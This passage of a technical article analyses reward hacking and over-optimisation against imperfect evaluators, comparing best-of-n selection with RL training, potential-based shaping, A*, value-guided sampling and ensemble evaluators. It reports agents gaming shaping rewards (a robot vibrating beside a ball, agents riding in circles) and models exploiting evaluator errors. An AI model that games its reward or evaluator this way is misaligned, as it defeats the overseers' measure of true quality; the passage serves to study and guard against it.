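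KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small even when a very rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose a nonsense output has a base probability of one in a billion and a score of a million. Training can raise its probability to one in a thousand, which adds about 1,000 to the average score but gives a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.013 nats. Best-of-2 gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, about fifteen times as large, but it can at most double the probability of any output.

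In the extreme form of this failure, called catastrophic Goodhart, the average score can rise without limit while true quality doesn't improve, even though the KL divergence stays small. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids catastrophic Goodhart if the scores are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some tails heavier than exponential ones but excludes Student-t tails. The average score can then grow no faster than a power of $\log n$.

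This comparison is between worst cases, and training doesn't always do more damage. A training run that stops after a few small updates may shift the model's outputs less than best-of-1,000 does. But someone has to choose and enforce that limit on training, whereas the number of candidates automatically limits best-of-n.

### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about the whole curve of true quality against selection strength. It covers any method with a single strength setting $\theta$, such as the number of candidates, under these conditions:

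- Raising $\theta$ shifts probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one increases with its score.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with $\theta$ is continuous in the score and increases with it.
- True quality is bounded and never negative.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't make a decline inevitable, because it allows steady improvement.

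The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs in the lower half of the evaluator's ranking and for those between the 90th and 97th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n meets all the theorem's conditions, and its expected quality is $0.5^n + 0.97^n - 0.9^n$. This changes direction twice, falling from 57% at $n=1$ to 29% at $n=4$, rising to 43% at $n=17$ and then falling again, to about 5% at $n=100$. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with $\theta$.

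Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at position $u$ in the evaluator's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards the top of the ranking, but it never exceeds $n$, the cap given earlier. Gui and colleagues show that $V_n$ can't switch between rising and falling more often than $Q$ does. If quality rises all the way up the ranking, adding candidates never lowers $V_n$. If quality rises to a single peak and then falls, $V_n$ has at most one peak. The formula uses only the ranking, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect best-of-n as long as their order stays the same.

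### Choosing less sharply

The simplest remedy is to choose $n$ well. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of outputs with both evaluator scores and true scores to estimate where the curve turns. The true scores have to be obtained, but only once, for calibration. The algorithm also relies on the curve turning at most once. In the counterexample above, a search for a turning point could return $n=4$, which is worse than not selecting at all.

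Yano and colleagues suggest a stopping rule that needs no true scores. It fits two normal distributions to the evaluator's scores, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers, and estimates the crossover from the two spreads. But if the evaluator tends to score wrong answers higher, the rule mislabels both groups.

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$) and returns the highest-scoring one. Without any training, it approximates the optimal KL-penalised model to within 0.007 nats when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its cap is $\mu + 1$, the average number of candidates. The method gives finer control over the strength of selection, but Khalaf and colleagues find that true quality can still rise and then collapse as $\mu$ increases.

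Soft best-of-n draws $n$ candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$. A temperature $\lambda$ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random candidate. (Khalaf and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of the temperature.) *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the result differs from the optimal KL-penalised model by at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$ nats. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 16 candidates, the bound is under 0.09 nats. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes selection sharper, lowering the bound to one nat takes about 5,500 candidates.

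The advantage of softening is that extra candidates stop adding much pressure. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that soft best-of-n moves the distribution by at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-B/\lambda}}$$

nats when scores lie in a range of width $B$. The quantity inside the logarithm is also a cap on how much any output's probability can grow. With 1,000 candidates and $B/\lambda = 2$, it is about 7, compared with 1,000 for ordinary best-of-n. Softening doesn't correct the evaluator, though. If the evaluator prefers bad outputs, soft best-of-n prefers them too, only less strongly.

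Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is how far the average true quality falls short of the best possible. Their bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the evaluator's single worst error, while their bound for soft best-of-n depends on an average of squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones. When the worst error is large enough compared with this average, soft best-of-n has the smaller bound at some temperature. These are only upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that soft best-of-n performs better. In a small test with another language model as the judge, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$ under a weak evaluator, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

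Whether ordinary best-of-n needs replacing depends partly on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block summarise a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues that measures expected true quality and assumes that the evaluator's average squared error is small. Best-of-n is generally suboptimal by that measure, and a more complicated rule that penalises moving away from the base model does better. If answers are either right or wrong, however, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal.

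Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, how often a judge with the true preferences would favour the selected output over one from the base model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal under this measure, up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks as $n$ grows, because good outputs become easier to find, and another that grows as $n$ times the share of pairs the evaluator ranks wrongly. If the evaluator gets 28% of pairs wrong, about the error rate that LeVine and colleagues measured, the second term grows so quickly that the bound guarantees nothing beyond a handful of candidates.

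They then remove the error term's growth with $n$ by drawing $N$ candidates and returning a random one from the top $N/M$, which is in effect a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. The error term now grows with $M$, not $N$, so drawing more candidates never weakens the guarantee. Any output's probability stays capped at about $M$ times its probability in a single draw. Someone still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common where people can tune $n$.

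The win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. If an evaluator overrates one very rare, very harmful output, the win rate hardly changes, which is partly why best-of-n looks better by this measure than by expected quality. The cap is the more useful guarantee for such failures because it limits how often they occur, however highly the evaluator scores them.

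## Proofs that a wrong guide can leave the goal unchanged

When an evaluator only guides the work, mathematicians can sometimes prove that its errors change how long the work takes but have little or no effect on the result. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on how often bad outputs get through, which may be the best available when the evaluator makes the final choice. Reinforcement learning, planning and language-model sampling each have a proof of the stronger kind.

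### A bonus that cancels itself

A reinforcement learning agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it. Engineers therefore add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

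Agents can end up collecting the small rewards meant to guide them instead of doing the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount two cases from the 1990s. A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated, and a bicycle-riding agent rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for a puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

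Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that an agent can't farm like this. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any bounded function of the state. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $N$ steps, the potential of every state in between enters once on arrival and once, with the opposite sign, on departure:

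$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policy that was best is still best.

The proof does not require $\Phi$ to be accurate. $\Phi$ could be a learned model of human approval, as long as nobody retrains it during the task and its scores are bounded. For a language model that reasons in steps, $s$ would be the solution so far, $\Phi$ could be a process reward model's score, and the ordinary reward would come from checking the final answer.

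Suppose an approval model scores state X at 5 and state Y at 0, and an agent can move back and forth between them. A plain bonus, equal to the score of the state the agent enters, adds 5 to its reward on every lap. With $\gamma = 1$, the potential difference adds 5 when the agent enters X and subtracts 5 when it leaves, so a full lap adds 0.

The same holds with discounting. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the agent start at Y, where it can finish the task at once for a reward of 20. With the plain bonus, endless laps have a discounted return of $5/(1-0.81)$, or about 26, so the agent never finishes. With the potential difference, entering X adds 4.5, and leaving it a step later subtracts 5, or 4.5 after discounting. Laps again add nothing, so the agent takes the 20.

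*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who wants to use an arbitrary approval model as a guide, without assuming anything about the task, therefore has to add it in this form.

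### Where the cancelling stops

The theorem describes the optimal policy, which an agent with limited training may not reach. Many agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that follows from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that such an agent, when trained with potential-based shaping, makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. Using a wrong approval model as the potential is therefore equivalent to starting with wrong Q-values, which the agent corrects only if it gets enough experience.

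Even with a perfect guide, an agent can learn slowly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as the potential. With initial Q-values of zero, the agent found a good route quickly. With initial values of 1 or −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. Under this potential, the best action in any state is worth exactly zero. An initial value of 1 therefore makes every untried action look better than the best one, and an initial value of −1 can make a mediocre action look good once the agent has tried it.

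Episodes that end create a second problem, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ no longer vanishes and the agent can influence the final state. Take plans A and B from earlier, which are truly worth 8 and 3 but score 7 and 9. Let the reward be a plan's true worth, let $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be three times the score. Apart from the shared starting term, finishing with A gives a total of $8 + 21 = 29$ and finishing with B gives $3 + 27 = 30$, so B becomes the optimal choice. The standard remedy, which Forbes and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Marek Grzes, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko point out that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit. The approval model's scores can then still guide the agent while a plan is unfinished, but its score for the finished plan doesn't affect the total.

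Engineers often retrain evaluators while an agent is learning, which creates another gap in the theorem's guarantee. Suppose state X scores 5 when the agent arrives and is rescored at 3 before it leaves. With $\gamma = 1$, subtracting the new score on departure leaves the agent with 2 extra points. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds if the agent loses on departure the same score that it gained on arrival.

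In practice, people use changing potentials without a proof that covers them. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. Its convergence proof requires $\eta$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.005 when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. In the paper's tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall value of $\eta$ was about 2.

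People often find it more natural to give advice about actions ("turn left here") than to score states. A potential that depends on the action shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares them. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to learn such a potential from arbitrary advice, and claimed that the agent could skip this correction if the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the proof was wrong because the correction has to use the current potential, not the initial one. On a four-square test grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the 2015 method never settled on the best route. The corrected method did, but it learned more slowly than an agent with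 no advice, even when the advice was good.

Behboudian and colleagues' method leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice and fades the bias to zero, after which the advice has no direct influence. The agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster from good advice. However, the researchers chose the fading time for each case, 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good, which requires knowing how good the advice is.

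### A* with a heuristic that overestimates

The planning algorithm A* keeps a frontier of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores the frontier state with the lowest $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$ next, where $g$ is the actual cost so far and $h$ is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. A model of human judgement could supply $h$ if it predicted how much work people think remains.

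Let $h^*(n)$ be the true remaining cost from state $n$, and let $C^*$ be the cost of the best solution. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost by more than $\varepsilon$, so that $h(n) \le h^*(n) + \varepsilon$, then A* returns a solution that costs at most $C^* + \varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the heuristic is zero at goal states, that every action has a positive cost, and that the search reopens a state when it finds a lower-cost path to it. This proof is an exercise in aimacode, an online collection of exercises for a standard AI textbook.

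1. Until A* returns a best solution, some state $p$ on a best path is waiting on the frontier with its lowest possible $g$. The starting state is such a state at first, and whenever A* explores one, it adds the next state on that path. *Faster Than Weighted A* uses the same lemma and credits it to Judea Pearl.
2. For that state, $f(p) = g(p) + h(p) \le g(p) + h^*(p) + \varepsilon = C^* + \varepsilon$.
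3. If A* returns some other solution of cost $C$, it took that goal state from the frontier while $p$ was waiting. A* always takes the lowest $f$, so $C \le f(p) \le C^* + \varepsilon$.

The bound depends only on the largest overestimate, not on the sum of the overestimates along the path, because $g$ replaces estimates with actual costs as the search advances. Underestimates don't affect the bound, though they can make the search much slower.

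Suppose the best route costs 10 and passes through a state $p$ that costs 4 to reach. The true remaining cost from $p$ is 6, but the heuristic estimates it as 9, so $f(p) = 4 + 9 = 13$. If another route costs 12 and has $f = 12$ at every state, A* returns that route, which costs 2 more than the best and is within the limit of 3. If the other route costs 14 instead, A* explores $p$ before finishing that route and finds the one that costs 10.

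For a learned heuristic, $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown. The average error on test states is easy to measure, but the bound depends on the worst overestimate along a best path, which the tests may not have covered. Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information*, avoid this problem by using two heuristics. An unreliable one determines the order of the search, and one that never overestimates guarantees the quality of the solution. The lowest $f$ on the frontier under the second heuristic is a lower limit on $C^*$. If that limit is 10 and the user will accept solutions up to 50% worse than the best, the search can safely return any solution that costs 15 or less. This guarantee holds no matter how wrong the first heuristic is.

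Pruning breaks the first step of the proof, because $p$ may no longer be on the frontier. It also means that underestimates can lead to much worse routes. Suppose $f(p) = 13$ as before, and another state $q$ costs 4 to reach and has an estimated remaining cost of 8, when the true figure is 96. Full A* explores $q$ first, because $f(q) = 12$. Once $f$ passes 13 on that branch, it returns to $p$ and finds the route that costs 10. A search that keeps only the state with the lowest $f$ discards $p$ at the start and returns a route that costs 100. That is 90 more than the route through $p$, although the heuristic never overestimates by more than 3. If the branch from $q$ were a dead end, the search would return nothing.

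### How small errors build up in step-by-step sampling

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a value model can steer them as they write. In Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the aim isn't to find the single best output but to sample from a target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,w(y),$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of writing $y$ and $w(y)$ is a weight for the finished output. The weight can be 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. It can also be $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, in which case the target is the same distribution that optimal training with a KL penalty produces.

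The true value $V^*$ of a partial output is the average weight of the finished outputs when the base model completes it. Choosing each token with probability proportional to its base probability times the value $V^*$ of the partial output with that token added gives exactly the target distribution. But computing $V^*$ is usually infeasible, so engineers instead use a value model $\hat V$ trained on sample completions.

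Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter alphabet to show how badly errors in a value model can distort step-by-step sampling. The base model picks $a$, $b$ or $c$ with equal probability at each of $H$ positions, and an output is valid if it has no $c$. The target therefore gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability at every position. Suppose the value model overrates every partial output that ends in $a$ by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and is otherwise correct. Step-by-step sampling then picks $a$ with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for an error of 10%.

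Over 100 letters, the bias adds about 2.4 a's to an expected 50. That is hard to detect, because the number of a's normally varies by about 5. Over 10,000 letters, the bias adds 238 a's, while the normal variation is only about 50. The number of extra a's grows with $H$ and the variation with $\sqrt H$, so the distance from the target grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it nears its maximum. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

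The errors build up because the terms don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Step-by-step sampling gives a complete output the probability

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})}{Z_h},$$

where $y_{1:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens and $Z_h$ is the average value of the possible next steps, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If $Z_h$ always equalled $\hat V(y_{1:h-1})$, each value would cancel against the next denominator and only the weight of the finished output would remain. Rohatgi and colleagues call a value model with this property consistent, and prove that its errors don't build up. A network trained to predict completions has no particular reason to be consistent.

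A value model can also fail by giving correct values one step late. In the second example, outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the target makes each digit a 1 with probability 73%. The value model gives each string the correct value of the string before its latest digit was added. Adding a 0 or a 1 therefore gives the same value, and step-by-step sampling produces each with probability 50%, just like the base model.

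### A walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a token, and the leaves are complete outputs. From a partial output $u$, the walk either moves to an extension, with weight equal to the extension's base probability times its estimated value, or deletes the last token, with weight $\hat V(u)$. At a leaf, it uses the exact weight $w(y)$ instead of an estimate. The walk also stays put half the time, which ensures that its distribution settles in the long run. The method generalises a walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for turning approximate counts into accurate random samples.

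The errors disappear because the walk can be described by weights on its links. The link between a partial output and its extension $v$ has weight $\pi_0(v)\hat V(v)$. Multiplying the weights of all the options at $u$ by $\pi_0(u)$ turns them into these link weights without changing the probabilities, so the walk always picks a link in proportion to its weight. By a standard result, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete output $y$ has only one link, to its parent, with weight $\pi_0(y)w(y)$. The long-run distribution among complete outputs is therefore exactly the target and doesn't depend on the values of partial outputs.

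For example, suppose the base model can produce two equally good and equally likely complete outputs, each through a different partial output. The correct value of both partial outputs is 1, but the value model gives the first a 10. Step-by-step sampling returns the first output 91% of the time. VGB also enters the first branch 91% of the time, but it then turns back with probability 10/11, compared with 1/2 in the other branch. The overrating raises the odds of entering the branch and the odds of turning back by the same factor, so in the long run the walk visits the two outputs equally often.

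The value model's errors still affect the running time. If every value is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, the number of moves needed grows as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, up to logarithmic factors. A factor-of-two error can therefore multiply the bound by 16. The walk may also stop at a partial output, so it must run about $H$ times to produce a complete one. Even so, it takes far less computation than drawing complete outputs and rejecting the invalid ones, which is equally exact and needs no guide. In the three-letter example with 32 letters, rejection takes about 430,000 draws per valid output, and the number grows exponentially with length.

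A value model can have a very small absolute error and still fail the condition on relative error. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is valid, and the model gives zero to every partial output in the first half. Its error there is never more than about one in a million, because the true values are that small, so it would score very well on an ordinary test of squared error. But finding the valid string would take about a million guesses. Giving a good partial output a value of zero cuts off that branch, just as an infinite estimate does in A*.

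Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't assume exact final weights and requires the values to be accurate only on average over the target's own outputs. This guarantee is much weaker. With 32 tokens and an average error factor of 1.1, it allows VGB to produce 90% of the target's outputs up to about 18,600 times less often than it should, and it is weaker still for the other 10%. But the factor grows in proportion to the number of tokens, not exponentially.

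Permanent pruning can fail even with perfect values. In another of their examples, a 40-digit binary string earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its second half is all zeros. Every string that starts with 1 earns about two millionths, and the rest earn nothing. On average, the base model does twice as well after a 1 as after a 0, so beam search discards every string that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 524,288 candidates. It ends with a reward of two millionths, whereas sampling from the target earns at least a third on average. (How beam search fares on real problems comes later.)

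### What happened in the experiments

The experiments use a slightly different method from the proofs. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at the first complete output, which they acknowledge can bias the results. In the two-branch example, stopping early returns the overrated output 65% of the time, which is better than the 91% of step-by-step sampling but still above the exact 50%.

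On the three-letter task with trained value models, VGB came closer to the target than step-by-step sampling for lengths from 5 to 10, and its advantage grew with length. On a task designed so that the value model learned some positions much later than others, VGB found valid outputs in less time.

The most informative test used a small language model trained from scratch to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones. Given an opening of only round brackets, the model completed it correctly just 2.8% of the time. The researchers trained a value model on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 outputs with each method. No exact check was available during sampling, so the value model also scored the finished outputs.

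| Method | Average steps per output | Correct | Different correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Highest-valued of 4 tokens at each step | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Highest-valued of 8 | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Highest-valued of 16 | 272 | 96.4% | 3 |
| Highest-valued of 32 | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |

VGB did much better than step-by-step sampling but took 23 times as many steps. Always taking the highest-valued token was slightly more accurate at its best setting, but its accuracy fell as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, and at 32 all its correct outputs were the same string. This looks like the decline from over-selection that the theory of best-of-n predicts, though the evidence comes from one opening and one value model.

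A variant of VGB that reverses direction less often was 96.4% correct in only 78 steps. In a second test, which unlike the first used the exact check at the end, that variant matched the target distribution no better than step-by-step sampling. Standard VGB matched it better on all 12 openings tested. Standard VGB also took fewer steps than unguided sampling with the same check on 10 of the 12, and saved the most steps where the base model was weakest.

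Results with ordinary language models were more modest. When a small model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better than step-by-step sampling, but it did no better on object types or variety. For sentences written without the letter "e", another language model rated VGB's output more coherent. In the Python task, VGB's accuracy advantage disappeared if the value model used only the base model's internal state at the latest token, so backtracking helps only if the value model can still detect earlier mistakes.

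### The criterion that has to be right

All three proofs assume that something other than the guide correctly defines the goal: the ordinary reward in shaping, the goal test and action costs in A*, and the weight of a finished output in VGB. If the learned evaluator also supplies that definition, each proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the results match the evaluator's preferences.

If an agent choosing between plans A and B is rewarded only with the evaluator's score for its finished plan, the optimal policy produces B. Adding a potential won't change that, even if the potential is based on the plans' true worth, because the theorem holds for accurate and inaccurate potentials alike. If a planner's goal test is an evaluator score of at least 6, both plans pass, and A* returns the one with the lower path cost. If VGB uses $w = e^{r}$ with the evaluator's scores, it returns B 88%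 of the time, as the KL-penalised model did. If it used the plans' true worth instead, it would return B 0.7% of the time.

The final criterion can be imperfect, but its errors affect the result. If VGB's final weights are wrong by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$, the long-run probabilities are wrong by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$, however long the output. But when the weight is $e^{r}$, an error of one point in the score $r$ changes the weight by a factor of 2.7. In reinforcement learning, an error of up to $\delta$ in every reward can reduce the total reward by as much as $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 points for $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A bounded potential can be wrong by any amount without reducing the total reward in the long run.

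The criterion also has to be practical to apply many times. A shaped agent needs its true reward throughout training, A* tests every state it takes from the frontier, and VGB needs the exact weight of each complete output it considers. Proof checkers and software tests can meet this requirement, but people usually can't. Measurements can meet it within a budget, which is why similar no-harm guarantees exist for experiments that an expert guides. If the true objective is human judgement, the evaluator often supplies the final criterion as well, and the proofs then don't protect against its errors.

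## Experiments that replace human judgement with a known score

Measuring exploitation takes more judgements of true quality than most researchers can afford to collect from people. They therefore either choose tasks that a program can mark or use a gold reward model in place of human judges.

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for the second approach in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters.

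1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.
2. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons. These evaluators learned only which answer won, as they would from human annotators.
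3. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one small evaluator at a time, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty.
4. The gold model then scored the results.

The design can't detect differences between the gold model and people. If the gold model overrates long answers, a system that learns to write long answers will seem to improve. All the evaluators also came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes. Exploiting a shared mistake raises the gold score too, so the experiment probably understates exploitation.

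### Two curves

Gao and colleagues write the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, with the base model's average set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers found these formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning (RL) can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

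If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 candidates. The score is already 0.99 with 16 candidates, and it is still 1.16 with 60,000, about 40 times the best number. In this example, drawing too many candidates wastes a lot of computing power but lowers the gold score only slightly.

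The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its coefficients come from a separate fit, so equal values of $\beta$ don't mean equal harm. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats and returns to the base model's level after 148.

The curves differ most in how easy it is to over-optimise. Whatever the coefficients, the RL curve returns to zero at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the divergence of its peak. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so losing the whole gain takes only about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak. In the best-of-n example, it would take about 200 billion candidates. Both figures extrapolate from the fitted curves, the second far beyond the data, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off.

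Better evaluators helped in both roles. $\beta$ fell smoothly as evaluators grew, and training them on more comparisons raised gold scores, although evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the evaluator more than one with 1.2 billion. The gap between evaluator score and gold score was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. By Turner's argument, a stronger actor should find more overrated plans. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they thought neither model could deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

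### The same score or the same distance

Judging which role is safer requires a way to tell when a training run and a best-of-n search have optimised equally hard. Gao and colleagues tried two measures, which gave conflicting results.

RL and best-of-n look similar at equal evaluator scores, although RL starts with a somewhat larger gap between evaluator score and gold score and then reaches a higher peak gold score. They look very different at equal KL divergence, because RL needs far more divergence both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. At any moderate divergence, RL therefore appears to do less damage.

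KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation different methods have done, as Gao and colleagues conclude. If training teaches a model to write "begin" wherever it used to write "start", the divergence rises, but neither score needs to change. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. In RL, much of the divergence comes from changes that have little to do with the score, which makes RL look cautious by this measure without making it safe.

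Equal evaluator score is a better basis for comparison, because both methods are raising that score. But it doesn't show how far each method will raise the score in practice. An engineer can push it much higher by training for another day than by drawing more candidates, because the number of candidates has to grow exponentially with the divergence. The published comparison also cuts off the RL curves at an evaluator score of 1.6 to keep the plot readable, so it leaves out the most heavily trained models. Both bases for comparison also rely on averages. Best-of-n caps the rate of rare, disastrous outputs and training does not, so two systems with the same average scores can produce such outputs at very different rates.

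Training therefore gets better results if someone can measure the true score along the way and stop at the peak. Otherwise best-of-n is the better choice, because overshooting with it is slow and takes a lot of compute. Both methods use the evaluator as the objective, however. Gao and colleagues list beam search and direct steering of the generated text among the methods left for future work.

### Several evaluators instead of one

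Coste and colleagues repeated the design in 2023 with open models to test whether a group of evaluators is harder to exploit than a single one. They trained five evaluators on the same comparisons from different random starting points and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the five scores times a weight $\lambda$).

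Suppose five evaluators score plan A at 7, 7, 6, 8 and 7, and plan B at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3. Averaging picks B, the worse plan, by 7.8 to 7. The lowest-score rule picks A by 6 to 3, and the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ picks A by 6.8 to about 4.9. But if the fifth evaluator had been trained on the same comparisons as the others, it might well have given B a 9 too, and then all three rules would have picked B.

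Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the comparisons deliberately mislabelled, to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, both cautious rules prevented any decline in the gold score, with and without the false labels. Averaging did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single evaluator, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

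This is some evidence that the training role is harder to protect, since the same five evaluators needed extra help there. But the experiment doesn't match the two methods for effort, which weakens the evidence. The role of the penalty is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues had found that it raised the gold score no more than stopping training earlier did, though they suspected the result depended on their settings.

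### When an accurate evaluator teaches badly

Comparisons between the roles can also go wrong because the two roles depend on different qualities in an evaluator. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so an evaluator that ranks every pair correctly always returns the best candidate. Training also uses the distances between scores.

Suppose an evaluator correctly ranks plan A above plan B, but by only 0.01 points, and a base model proposes the two equally often. Best-of-10 returns A 99.9% of the time. Optimizing the model with a KL penalty of weight 1 raises the share of A, at the optimum, only from 50% to 50.25%.

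Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would fix this example. But an evaluator may use most of its range on outputs the model rarely writes and give nearly equal scores to the rest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then slow. If $V$ is the variance of the scores across the model's own outputs, the time needed to raise the average true score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.

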